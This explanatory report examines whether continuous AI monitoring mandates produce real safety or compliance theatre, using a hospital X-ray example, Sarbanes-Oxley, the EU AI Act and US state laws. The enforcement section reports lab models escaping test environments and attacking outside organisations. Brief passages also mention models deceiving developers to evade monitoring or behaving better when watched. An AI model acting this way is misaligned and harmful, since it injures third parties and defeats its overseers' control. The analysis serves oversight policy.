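# Continuous AI monitoring mandates: when they yield real safety and when they yield compliance theatre

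## Monitoring mandates, internal control reports and decoupling

A monitoring mandate is a binding duty to keep observing an AI system after release and to act on the findings. The European Union's AI Act contains one, called post-market monitoring, which requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market) to collect and review data on the system in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, holds much of that data. Lawmakers want such duties because testing before release misses a good deal. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that the risks come from real-world use, and that evaluations before release cannot fully predict how a system will interact with people, institutions and other software.

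A company can file signed monitoring records every month for years and still miss a serious failure. What determines whether a mandate leads people to find and fix failures, or mainly to produce records?

### The five links

Take a hospital that uses an AI system to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. In March the hospital replaces one of its scanners. Images from the new machine look slightly different, and the system starts to rank some collapsed lungs as routine. Patients who should wait ten minutes wait six hours. For monitoring to help them, five things have to happen:

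1. Observe. The hospital records each ranking, along with what the radiologist later found in the same image.
2. Detect. A person or a program compares the two and notices that the system now ranks more collapsed lungs as routine, and only on the new scanner.
3. Escalate. The finding reaches someone with the authority to change how the hospital uses the system.
4. Correct. That person takes the new scanner's images out of the automatic queue, the provider repairs the model, and somebody checks the repair on fresh images.
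5. Report. The hospital tells the provider, and the provider tells the regulator and the other hospitals that own the same scanner.

(Two terms come up constantly in this field. The radiologist's finding is the ground truth, the confirmed outcome against which one can score a system's output. The change in the images is a case of drift, which covers any change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes.)

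Losses along the chain add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system fails in ten distinct ways over a year. The logs hold enough data to reveal eight of them, the checks flag six, four are reported to someone who can act, and that person fixes three. The detection rate, the share of real failures that monitoring finds, is 60%, but patients benefit only from the 30% that are fixed. The hospital can still give an auditor all twelve monthly reports. Careful work at a later step cannot recover what an earlier step lost. A hospital that never records the radiologists' findings has nothing to compare the rankings with, however good its written escalation procedure is.

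Experience outside AI supports the same conclusion. According to Stein and colleagues, incident reporting in healthcare works best when it connects to standardised corrective actions, and the US drug regulator's monitoring of medicines helps it add warning labels or, in extreme cases, withdraw products. They also cite transport safety boards, whose accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. Their position paper gives each case only about a sentence, so it supports the direction of the claim but provides little information about the size of the effect. Still, the difference between high-income and other countries suggests that similar formal arrangements may produce quite different results depending on the conditions around them.

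### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Accounting has a much longer record of a comparable duty. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at large US companies, including Enron and WorldCom. Its relevant parts concern internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. In *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, the PCAOB explains that Section 404 of the act covers only these controls, not a company's controls over its operations or its compliance with other laws.

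Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They must also certify that they are responsible for the internal controls, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and set out their conclusions in it. They must disclose to the company's auditors and the board's audit committee any significant deficiencies in the controls, and any fraud, large or small, that involves management or anyone else with a significant role in the controls. The officers must also indicate whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation, including any corrective action.

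Section 404(a) also requires each annual report to contain an internal control report in which management accepts responsibility for the controls and assesses how effective they were at the end of the fiscal year.

Section 404(b) requires the independent accounting firm that audits the company to attest to management's assessment. To do this, the firm must test the controls and sign an opinion on them.

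Every public company must make the 404(a) assessment, but many are exempt from the 404(b) attestation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), lists the exemptions: companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, companies with up to $700 million of such shares but under $100 million in annual revenue, and "emerging growth companies" with revenue below $1.235 billion, for at most five years. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed new size categories. By its own estimate, which Mondaq reports, 80.8% of public companies would then be in the category exempt from attestation, up from 64.6% now. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal in its current form, arguing that it turns what Congress designed as a temporary on-ramp for new companies into a permanent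 default.

Under the PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2201*, a company's controls cannot be called effective if they have even one material weakness. *CFO's Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses*, from the advisory firm CFGI, reproduces the PCAOB's definition of a material weakness as a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. "Material" roughly means large or important enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. Under the standard, a material weakness can exist even when the accounts are correct.

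Of the five links, the act covers detection (management must evaluate), escalation (the officers must tell the auditors and the audit committee) and reporting, but it contains no general duty to correct. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) stress in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies, that the act did not require any particular change in companies' controls. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance of proper accounts, and a company that believes its system meets that standard may keep it even if its auditors see significant weaknesses. Section 404 forced the company to disclose the weaknesses, and relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to make it fix them. Drafters of AI rules who hope that transparency alone will bring about repairs are making the same assumption.

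### Why accounting is a useful comparison, and where it stops being one

Larger companies have had to obtain attestations since 2004, and researchers have studied the results for most of that time. All public companies must also file the 404(a) assessment, so management's reports largely avoid a problem with voluntary reporting, where researchers can't tell whether monitoring made companies careful or careful companies chose to publish their results. The problem remains for attestation, because exempt companies differ from the others in size and age.

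The biggest advantage is the restatement, a company's published correction of accounts it had already issued. If a company reports effective controls at the end of 2021, then announces in 2023 that its 2021 revenue was materially overstated, a researcher can compare the two documents and conclude that the 2021 control report was probably wrong. With data from thousands of companies, researchers can test whether control reports warn of errors at all, as discussed in "Getting companies to report the weaknesses they find". AI monitoring has no comparably clear check. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments and the public receive very little information about how people use AI and with what effects.

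Restatements are still an imperfect ground truth. If a company reports effective controls and later restates, its control report was probably wrong, but a single case can't prove it, because effective controls provide only reasonable assurance and some errors will get past good ones. The absence of a restatement is even weaker evidence that a reported material weakness was a false alarm, since a weakness can exist without any misstatement and undiscovered errors are never restated. Counts of restatements therefore give a floor on the number of bad control reports, and how far the true number exceeds it is unknown.

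A second limit is that the full control assessment is annual, despite the quarterly certifications, and describes the controls on a single day. Under *AS 2201*, the auditor needs evidence about the quarterly controls that matter to the year-end conclusion, but does not need sufficient evidence for each quarter separately. Companies must disclose any change during the latest quarter that materially affects their controls, as the PCAOB notes in *Auditing Standard No. 4*, so investors hear of some repairs sooner, but this is still far from continuous monitoring. An annual assessment may suit a payments process that changes every few years, but the hospital with the new scanner would have sorted X-rays wrongly from March until the year-end review.

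Coates and Srinivasan found that the quality of financial reporting appears to have risen after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that research attributing the rise to the act is weak. They judged the evidence on the act's net benefit to society inconclusive. Accounting research provides better evidence on how reports about controls relate to what later turns out to have been true.

### Decoupling

The classic explanation of why organisations put effort into monitoring and get little from it comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures not only to coordinate the work, as the usual theory of the time held, but also because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the mark of a responsible organisation. Having the expected structure brings legitimacy and resources whether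 or not it makes the work go better. But that structure often gets in the way of the work, so organisations protect both the structure and the work by decoupling them, which means "building gaps between their formal structures and actual work activities".

Meyer and Rowan describe an organisation that puts up No Smoking signs because a building without them invites a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another commissions economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes. The analyses reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can use them to show that they followed prudent procedures. A monitoring log could easily serve the same two purposes. Meyer and Rowan illustrated a theory but did not measure how common decoupling is, so their essay gives a reason to look for it in AI monitoring but no evidence that it occurs there.

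Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. The familiar kind is policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation has a policy but people do not carry it out. At the hospital, the written procedure requires a weekly review of cases in which the radiologist disagreed with the system, but nobody has opened the list of those cases since June.

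Means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it does not serve its purpose, is harder to spot. The hospital's staff attend the weekly meeting, go through the dashboard line by line and keep accurate minutes. The dashboard shows the number of images processed, the time per image and the average urgency score. None of these changes noticeably when the system misjudges a few collapsed lungs on one scanner, so those patients still wait six hours.

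Bromley and Powell consider this second form more prevalent and more consequential than the first. They expect it where the link between means and ends is opaque. In their account, when organisations try to monitor and evaluate such activities anyway, internal structures grow more complex, reform never stops, and resources are often diverted from the core goal. Much AI monitoring appears to fit this description, because it is often unclear which measurements would reveal a harmful failure, but whether it fits in practice is an empirical question. "Making findings change decisions inside the company" covers why organisations decouple.

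The distinction matters to inspectors because the two failures need different checks. An inspector can catch the unread list by asking for proof that the reviews took place. The useless dashboard passes that check because its reviews did take place, and stricter demands for proof would only lead to more detailed minutes. To catch it, the inspector has to compare what the dashboard showed with what happened to patients. Research on corporate social responsibility has moved in a similar direction. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers to shift their focus from whether companies implement their programmes to how the programmes affect society and the environment.

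### A working test

Compliance theatre is activity that meets the formal terms of a rule without improving the detection or correction of failures. It does not depend on motive, so the weekly dashboard meeting is theatre even though the staff there are sincere. Decoupling is the gap inside the organisation, and it results in theatre when the rule accepts that gap as compliance. Even the unread list may satisfy the law if it requires only that the hospital have a review procedure.

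A mandate yields safety if it raises the share of real failures that people find and correct, or if it shortens the time to correction. If a hospital used to fix three failures in ten and now fixes six, the mandate has probably done some good. The same is true if it still fixes three but takes a week to fix each one instead of four months. More alerts, longer reports and a bigger monitoring team are not safety gains by themselves. The measure also has to account for severity, since a programme could otherwise raise its score by catching dozens of mislabelled files while cases of collapsed lung go undetected.

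The test is hard to apply because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the mandate, and this is where the research on Sarbanes-Oxley is weakest. It also requires a count of real failures, including those the monitoring missed. If a hospital's log shows twelve failures this year and four last year, the hospital may have a worse system or a better monitor, and someone would have to recheck the X-rays to find out which.

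## What AI monitoring rules require companies to produce

Inspectors look for breaches of a rule, so what they examine depends on what would count as a breach. Inspectors who visit a hospital, for example, will rarely recheck its X-rays. One way to understand a monitoring mandate is to ask what evidence an inspector would need to prove that a company broke it.

An inspector can prove a breach of a document rule by showing that the company lacks a required document, such as a monitoring plan. For an activity rule, the inspector has to show that somebody failed to do something required, such as analysing the data each month. A company can write the plan, do everything in it and still breach a result rule if its monitoring misses too many failures or finds them too late. For example, a hypothetical result rule might require a company to find nine in ten of the collapsed-lung cases that its AI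 system misranks, within two weeks.

An activity rule is enough to catch the hospital that left its list of disagreements unread, but catching the one with the useless dashboard requires a result rule.

Lawmakers have reasons to avoid rules that require results. Someone must establish the ground truth, which at the hospital means paying radiologists to reread a sample of images. Serious failures may also be so rare that missing one case out of three is weak evidence about the quality of the monitoring. Most mandates require both documents and activities, often within a single article, so they have to be read clause by clause.

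### The EU AI Act's monitoring articles

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The X-ray system would normally count as high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device.

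Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. This is a design rule, so an inspector proves a breach by showing that the system can't keep the necessary logs. The article lists what each log must contain only for remote biometric identification. The X-ray system could therefore record every ranking but never the radiologist's finding, which is probably stored in a different hospital database.

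Article 26 requires deployers, such as the hospital, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These are mostly activity duties, but the activity largely depends on the provider's instructions. If they require only a monthly check that the software is running, that is roughly all the monitoring the hospital has to do. A hospital that deletes logs after the six-month minimum would have none from March if someone asked about the new scanner in October.

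Article 72 contains the central duty. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires a provider to "establish and document" a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to evaluate whether the system still meets the act's requirements. It must also include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

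Article 72 therefore requires the provider both to document its monitoring and to carry it out. It doesn't specify what share of failures the provider must find, how quickly it must find them or how often it must look. The closest it comes to requiring a result is its reference to the act's other requirements. One of these, Article 15, requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. An inspector could compare the declared figure with the hospital's records, but that would test the X-ray system rather than the monitoring. Overall accuracy would also hardly change if the system misjudged a few collapsed lungs on one scanner.

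The article also does little to guarantee providers access to data. It says that relevant data "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither clearly entitles the provider to the radiologists' findings, so a careful provider would have to secure them by contract. The act's stated purpose is more ambitious than these duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, monitoring should let providers learn from how people use their systems and take timely corrective action.

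### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the outer limits:

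- 15 days in the ordinary case
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states

A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

All these periods start on the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so an inspector can prove that a company reported late only by proving that somebody knew. A provider with poor monitoring becomes aware of fewer incidents and therefore has fewer deadlines to meet. At the hospital, doctors may notice each delayed patient and blame a busy night. If nobody connects the delays with the AI system, it is hard to say that any deadline has started.

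Once a provider has reported, Article 73 is fairly demanding. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has told the authorities. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. Sarbanes-Oxley has no comparable duty to correct, so on paper the AI Act covers one more of the five links. The duty depends on someone having found the incident, however, and it doesn't reach failures that fall short of serious harm. (A separate article, Article 20, requires providers to correct systems that they have reason to consider non-compliant.)

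For AI that is a medical device, such as the X-ray system, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The company would normally report a death caused by a delayed reading under the older rules for medical devices. This avoids duplicate reports, but a count of AI Act incident reports would leave out most physical harm from medical AI.

Much of the system for receiving reports was also missing in mid-2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. The final guidance was due in August 2025 but had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Member states also had to designate supervisory authorities by August 2025. The Forum lists only five that had notified the Commission of a final national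 contact point (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania), and three more whose notifications awaited a national decision.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

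Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. They belong to Chapter IX, and the amended timetable, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, makes no exception for that chapter. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that define those systems to later dates, along with the rest of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Articles 12 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably have little or no practical effect until those rules apply, although the regulation doesn't state this explicitly.

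The exemption for older systems matters more. Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before that date may keep selling more units without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

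Drift is one of the main reasons to monitor a system after release, and it often happens without any change to the system's design. Suppose a provider puts the X-ray system on sale in early 2028, and a private hospital replaces its scanner in 2029. The new scanner changes the images but not the system's design, so the AI Act's monitoring duties would not apply when the system starts to misrank collapsed lungs. Medical device law has its own monitoring duties, which would reduce the problem here, but hiring software on sale before December 2027 may not be subject to any comparable duties.

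### A flexible plan or an empty one

The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans and a list of elements every plan must contain. The amended article instead calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template is voluntary, according to the recitals. That deadline falls three months before the duties of hiring software providers begin.

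The recitals justify the change on the grounds that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organisation, and this argument has some merit. The X-ray system gets its ground truth within hours, when a radiologist reads the image. With software that screens job applicants, the provider may need a year to find out whether a new employee works out, and may never find out how rejected applicants would have done. A single list of required measures would fit one of these systems badly, and its provider would fill in the form only to comply.

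Without a required list, an inspector has little to measure a weak plan against. A provider could promise to count the images its system processes and review the total every quarter. An authority might argue that this isn't "relevant data" on performance, but it would have to win that argument case by case, against companies that know their systems much better. This leaves room for means–ends decoupling, because the law largely lets companies decide which activities serve the purpose.

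A binding template alone wouldn't have fixed this, since a company can still fill it in badly. It would help more to require every plan to name the failures it should catch, the ground truth it will use and the longest acceptable delay before someone notices a failure. Providers could still choose measures that suit their systems, and inspectors would have specific commitments to check. The Commission can ask for these details in its template, but the providers with the worst answers can ignore it as long as it remains voluntary.

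Smaller providers may also supply their technical documentation, including the monitoring plan, in a simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option to companies with up to 749 employees and €150 million in annual turnover.

### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable ones, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce those risks. They must also track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how they will comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in another way.

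Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to keep gathering information after release, for example through user feedback and bug bounties, and to check whether a model's risks remain acceptable. First reports of serious incidents are due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. As in Article 73, these periods start when the provider becomes aware, in this case that its model was involved. The provider writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. An inspector can check whether a company keeps its promises, but the Code sets no minimum detection rate for judging those promises.

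Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles. Roughly, a risk owner manages a risk, support and monitoring staff help the owner track it, the people responsible for assurance check whether the whole process is adequate, and a senior body oversees them all. Each provider must describe this division in its safety framework, which is a document, and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is an activity. Assurance could extend to results if somebody tests what the monitoring misses, but the Code lets internal staff do this work and calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate". "What an independent check adds" covers the proposals for outside auditors.

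The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus gave the Office a second set of powers, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions, including for products under Annex I. Providers of any such systems that are high-risk will report serious incidents to the Office. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office can enter premises, copy records, order a company to explain its systems or preserve data, and appoint independent experts. It can also make a company's offers to improve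 binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

Article 99(4) lists the breaches that carry the act's standard fines for companies, but it omits Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. To penalise breaches of those two articles, national authorities have to rely on their own country's penalty rules or on related duties, such as running a quality management system. The new Article 75c lets the AI Office impose the standard fines for a breach of any applicable provision, whether or not Article 99(4) lists it.

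These powers go further than the duties they enforce. The Office could preserve a company's logs, have experts recheck them and find that the monitoring missed half of the serious failures. Missing half isn't a breach in itself, so the Office would still have to argue that the company's plan or analysis was inadequate.

### The first enforcement test

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents these requests as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules.

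As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

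*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports a dispute over whether the act covers these incidents. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an exemption for AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another provision excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be an activity breach, so the Commission would have to show that the companies assessed the risk badly, with the hacking as evidence rather than as the offence.

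Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. If they are not, regulators might hear of the next escape only if the company discloses it or the victim notices.

### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. By default, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15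 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The framework is a document, but companies must follow it, so the attorney general can act against one that publishes a good policy and ignores it. The law therefore addresses policy–practice decoupling, but it does less about a framework that is followed and doesn't work. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI agent hacking another company without injuring anyone may well fall outside the definition, even though the Commission is now asking about this kind of event.

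New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model with a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. (New York City's separate law on hiring audits comes up in "Making findings change decisions inside the company".)

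US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and bar them from deploying a system if they refuse. The government would see test results directly, which neither state law guarantees. But the bill focuses on testing, so it would do less to address failures that appear only after a system is in use.

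### The rules compared

The deadlines in these laws and in the Code start when a company learns of a failure, so they do not limit how long a failure may go unnoticed.

| Rule | Who monitors | What the company must produce | Who sees it | Detection standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Provider builds in the logging | A system that records events automatically | Provider and deployer; authorities on request | None |
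| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Checks that follow the provider's instructions; logs for at least six months; warnings of risks and incidents | Provider; authorities for risks and serious incidents | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Monitoring plan; documented collection and analysis of data | Authorities and outside assessors, through the technical documentation | None; provider evaluates compliance with the act's other requirements |
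| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider, often relying on the deployer | Incident report within 2, 10 or 15 days; investigation; corrective action | National authority or AI Office | None; time runs from awareness |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory that provides the model | Safety framework; model reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | None; provider sets its own risk criteria |
| California | Large frontier developer | Safety framework; model reports; risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours | Public for the framework and model reports; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | None |
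| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Public for the framework; state for incidents | None |

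## Choosing what to measure and how fast a failure must be found

None of the rules compared above sets a detection rate, and Article 72 leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider. The failures a provider can find therefore depend on what it chooses to measure. The measures that are easiest to collect update every second and need no human judgement, while the harder ones require someone to find out what was really wrong with the patient.

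We can compare them using invented numbers for the hospital with the new scanner. The hospital's system screens 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 200 show a collapsed lung. Before the new scanner arrived, the system ranked 160 of those as urgent, giving it a sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) of 80%. The new scanner takes 30% of the images, including 60 that show a collapsed lung, and the system now catches 8 of those 60 instead of 48. Overall it catches 120 of 200, a sensitivity of 60%, and 40 more patients a month wait for hours.

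### Uptime, inputs and outputs

Uptime is the share of time a system is available. After the scanner change, the X-ray system still answers every request within a second, so its uptime stays perfect. A hospital needs to know when the system is down, but Stein and colleagues point out that competitive markets already reward low downtime. A mandate that a company can satisfy with uptime charts mostly requires what its customers already demand.

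Input drift statistics compare recent inputs with older ones. The hospital keeps a reference set of images from a period when the system worked well, sorts them into groups by some property such as brightness, and checks each week whether new images fall into those groups in the same proportions. A common measure is the population stability index. For each group, the hospital subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share. The index is the sum of these results, and zero means no change. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 counts as stable and anything over 0.25 as a large shift.

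Suppose 30% of the old images were dark, 40% medium and 30% bright, while the new scanner produces 10% dark, 40% medium and 50% bright. For the new scanner alone, the index is 0.32, which is a clear alarm. Across the whole hospital, the shares move only to 24%, 40% and 36%, and the index is 0.02. If the hospital calculates only the overall figure, its drift chart shows no alarm while missed collapsed lungs rise from 40 to 80.

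Calculating the index for each scanner would fix this, but no comparison of inputs can catch a failure that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the provider ships an update that ranks small collapsed lungs lower, the images stay the same. Input statistics can also raise false alarms. A flu season may bring in older patients and raise the index while the system works as well as ever. So an input alarm is a good reason to check outcomes, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the system is working.

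Output statistics track what the system produces, such as the number of images it ranks as urgent. They catch gross failures well, such as a system that flags nothing after a botched update. Suppose the X-ray system used to flag 1,000 images a month, most of them false alarms, and now flags 960. Chance alone moves a count like this by about 30 in a typical month, so a drop of 40 won't stand out until it has lasted for some time. Even then, the hospital can't tell from the count whether the system is missing collapsed lungs or fewer patients have them.

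### Confirmed outcomes

The direct method is to check the system's rankings against what radiologists found. Someone takes a set of images and counts how many of the confirmed collapsed lungs the system had ranked as urgent. The set has to include images the system ranked as routine, because the missed cases are among them.

Somebody follows up the flagged images anyway, but checking only those gives the system's precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision can rise while the system gets worse. If the X-ray system began flagging fewer images, say 700, and 120 of them showed a collapsed lung, its precision would go from 16% to 17% even though it missed twice as many collapsed lungs as before.

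Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The scanner problem adds 40 errors among 10,000 images, which lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A system that ranked every image as routine would be right 98% of the time, compared with 91% for the X-ray system when it worked properly.

### Complaints and logs

Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. A radiologist who finds three collapsed lungs at the bottom of the X-ray queue in one night may call the provider long before any monitored metric changes. But people can only complain about what they notice, and a patient who waits six hours probably doesn't know that software ranked the X-ray.

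*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with complaints. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One participant expected only unhappy users to respond to automated requests for feedback. The report also cites Dai and colleagues, who say people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or if they don't know they can. Complaints may therefore rise because the system got worse or because reporting got easier. They are useful as leads, but a company can't calculate a detection rate from them.

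Reviewing logs matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by operating other software. Suppose an agent books the right follow-up scan on the right day but also copies the patient's records to an outside service. Scoring only the outcome would count this as a success. To find the problem, a person or another AI model has to read the agent's log.

This works only if the record is complete and someone recognises what is wrong in it. Participants in the NIST workshops said that logging is difficult across systems that run on many machines, and that employers have no record when employees use AI through personal accounts. Logs also contain private information, which limits who may read them. Some of the researchers whose work Rao and colleagues review warn that human reviewers may not keep up with the volume, and that a model may behave better when it can detect monitoring.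 A company can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting known faults (see "Testing whether a monitoring programme works").

### How long the failure lasts

At the hospital, radiologists eventually read every image, so ground truth exists for all 10,000, but it is stored in a different database from the system's rankings. Suppose staff match the two by hand for a random tenth of the images. That gives them about 20 confirmed collapsed lungs a month, which we will treat as exactly 20, and the system should have caught about 16 of them. In a sample this small, it will sometimes catch only 13 or 14 by chance, so the hospital decides to raise an alarm only if the system caught 10 or fewer.

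If each collapsed lung has the same chance of being caught, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. At a sensitivity of 80%, the chance of catching 10 or fewer out of 20 is the sum of C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20−k) for k from 0 to 10, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 20. This is 0.26%, or one false alarm in about 32 years of monthly checks. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the same calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 gives about 24%. The alarm then takes about four months to fire on average (1 ÷ 0.24), and the hospital misses about 160 extra cases in that time, at 40 a month.

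A hospital would have about a one-in-three chance of still waiting for the alarm after four months, and about a one-in-ten chance after eight.

If the hospital links the two databases and confirms all 200 cases, it will almost certainly find the fall in sensitivity in the first month. The table adds two options in between. Its figures apply if sensitivity falls at the start of a month and staff finish confirming the cases at the end of each month.

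| Images confirmed | Collapsed lungs among them | Alarm if the system caught | False-alarm rate per month | Chance of an alarm in each month after the fall | Average time to alarm | Extra missed cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 20 | 10 or fewer | 0.26% | 24% | 4.1 months | About 160 |
| A tenth | 20 | 12 or fewer | 3.2% | 58% | 1.7 months | About 70 |
| A fifth | 40 | 25 or fewer | 0.8% | 68% | 1.5 months | About 60 |
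| All | 200 | 143 or fewer | 0.25% | Over 99.9% | 1 month | 40 |

The easiest improvement is a less strict threshold. By allowing only one false alarm in 32 years, the hospital has protected its staff's time at the patients' expense. With an alarm at 12 or fewer, it would investigate a false alarm about every two and a half years, but it would spare more than 90 patients a long wait each time sensitivity really fell this far.

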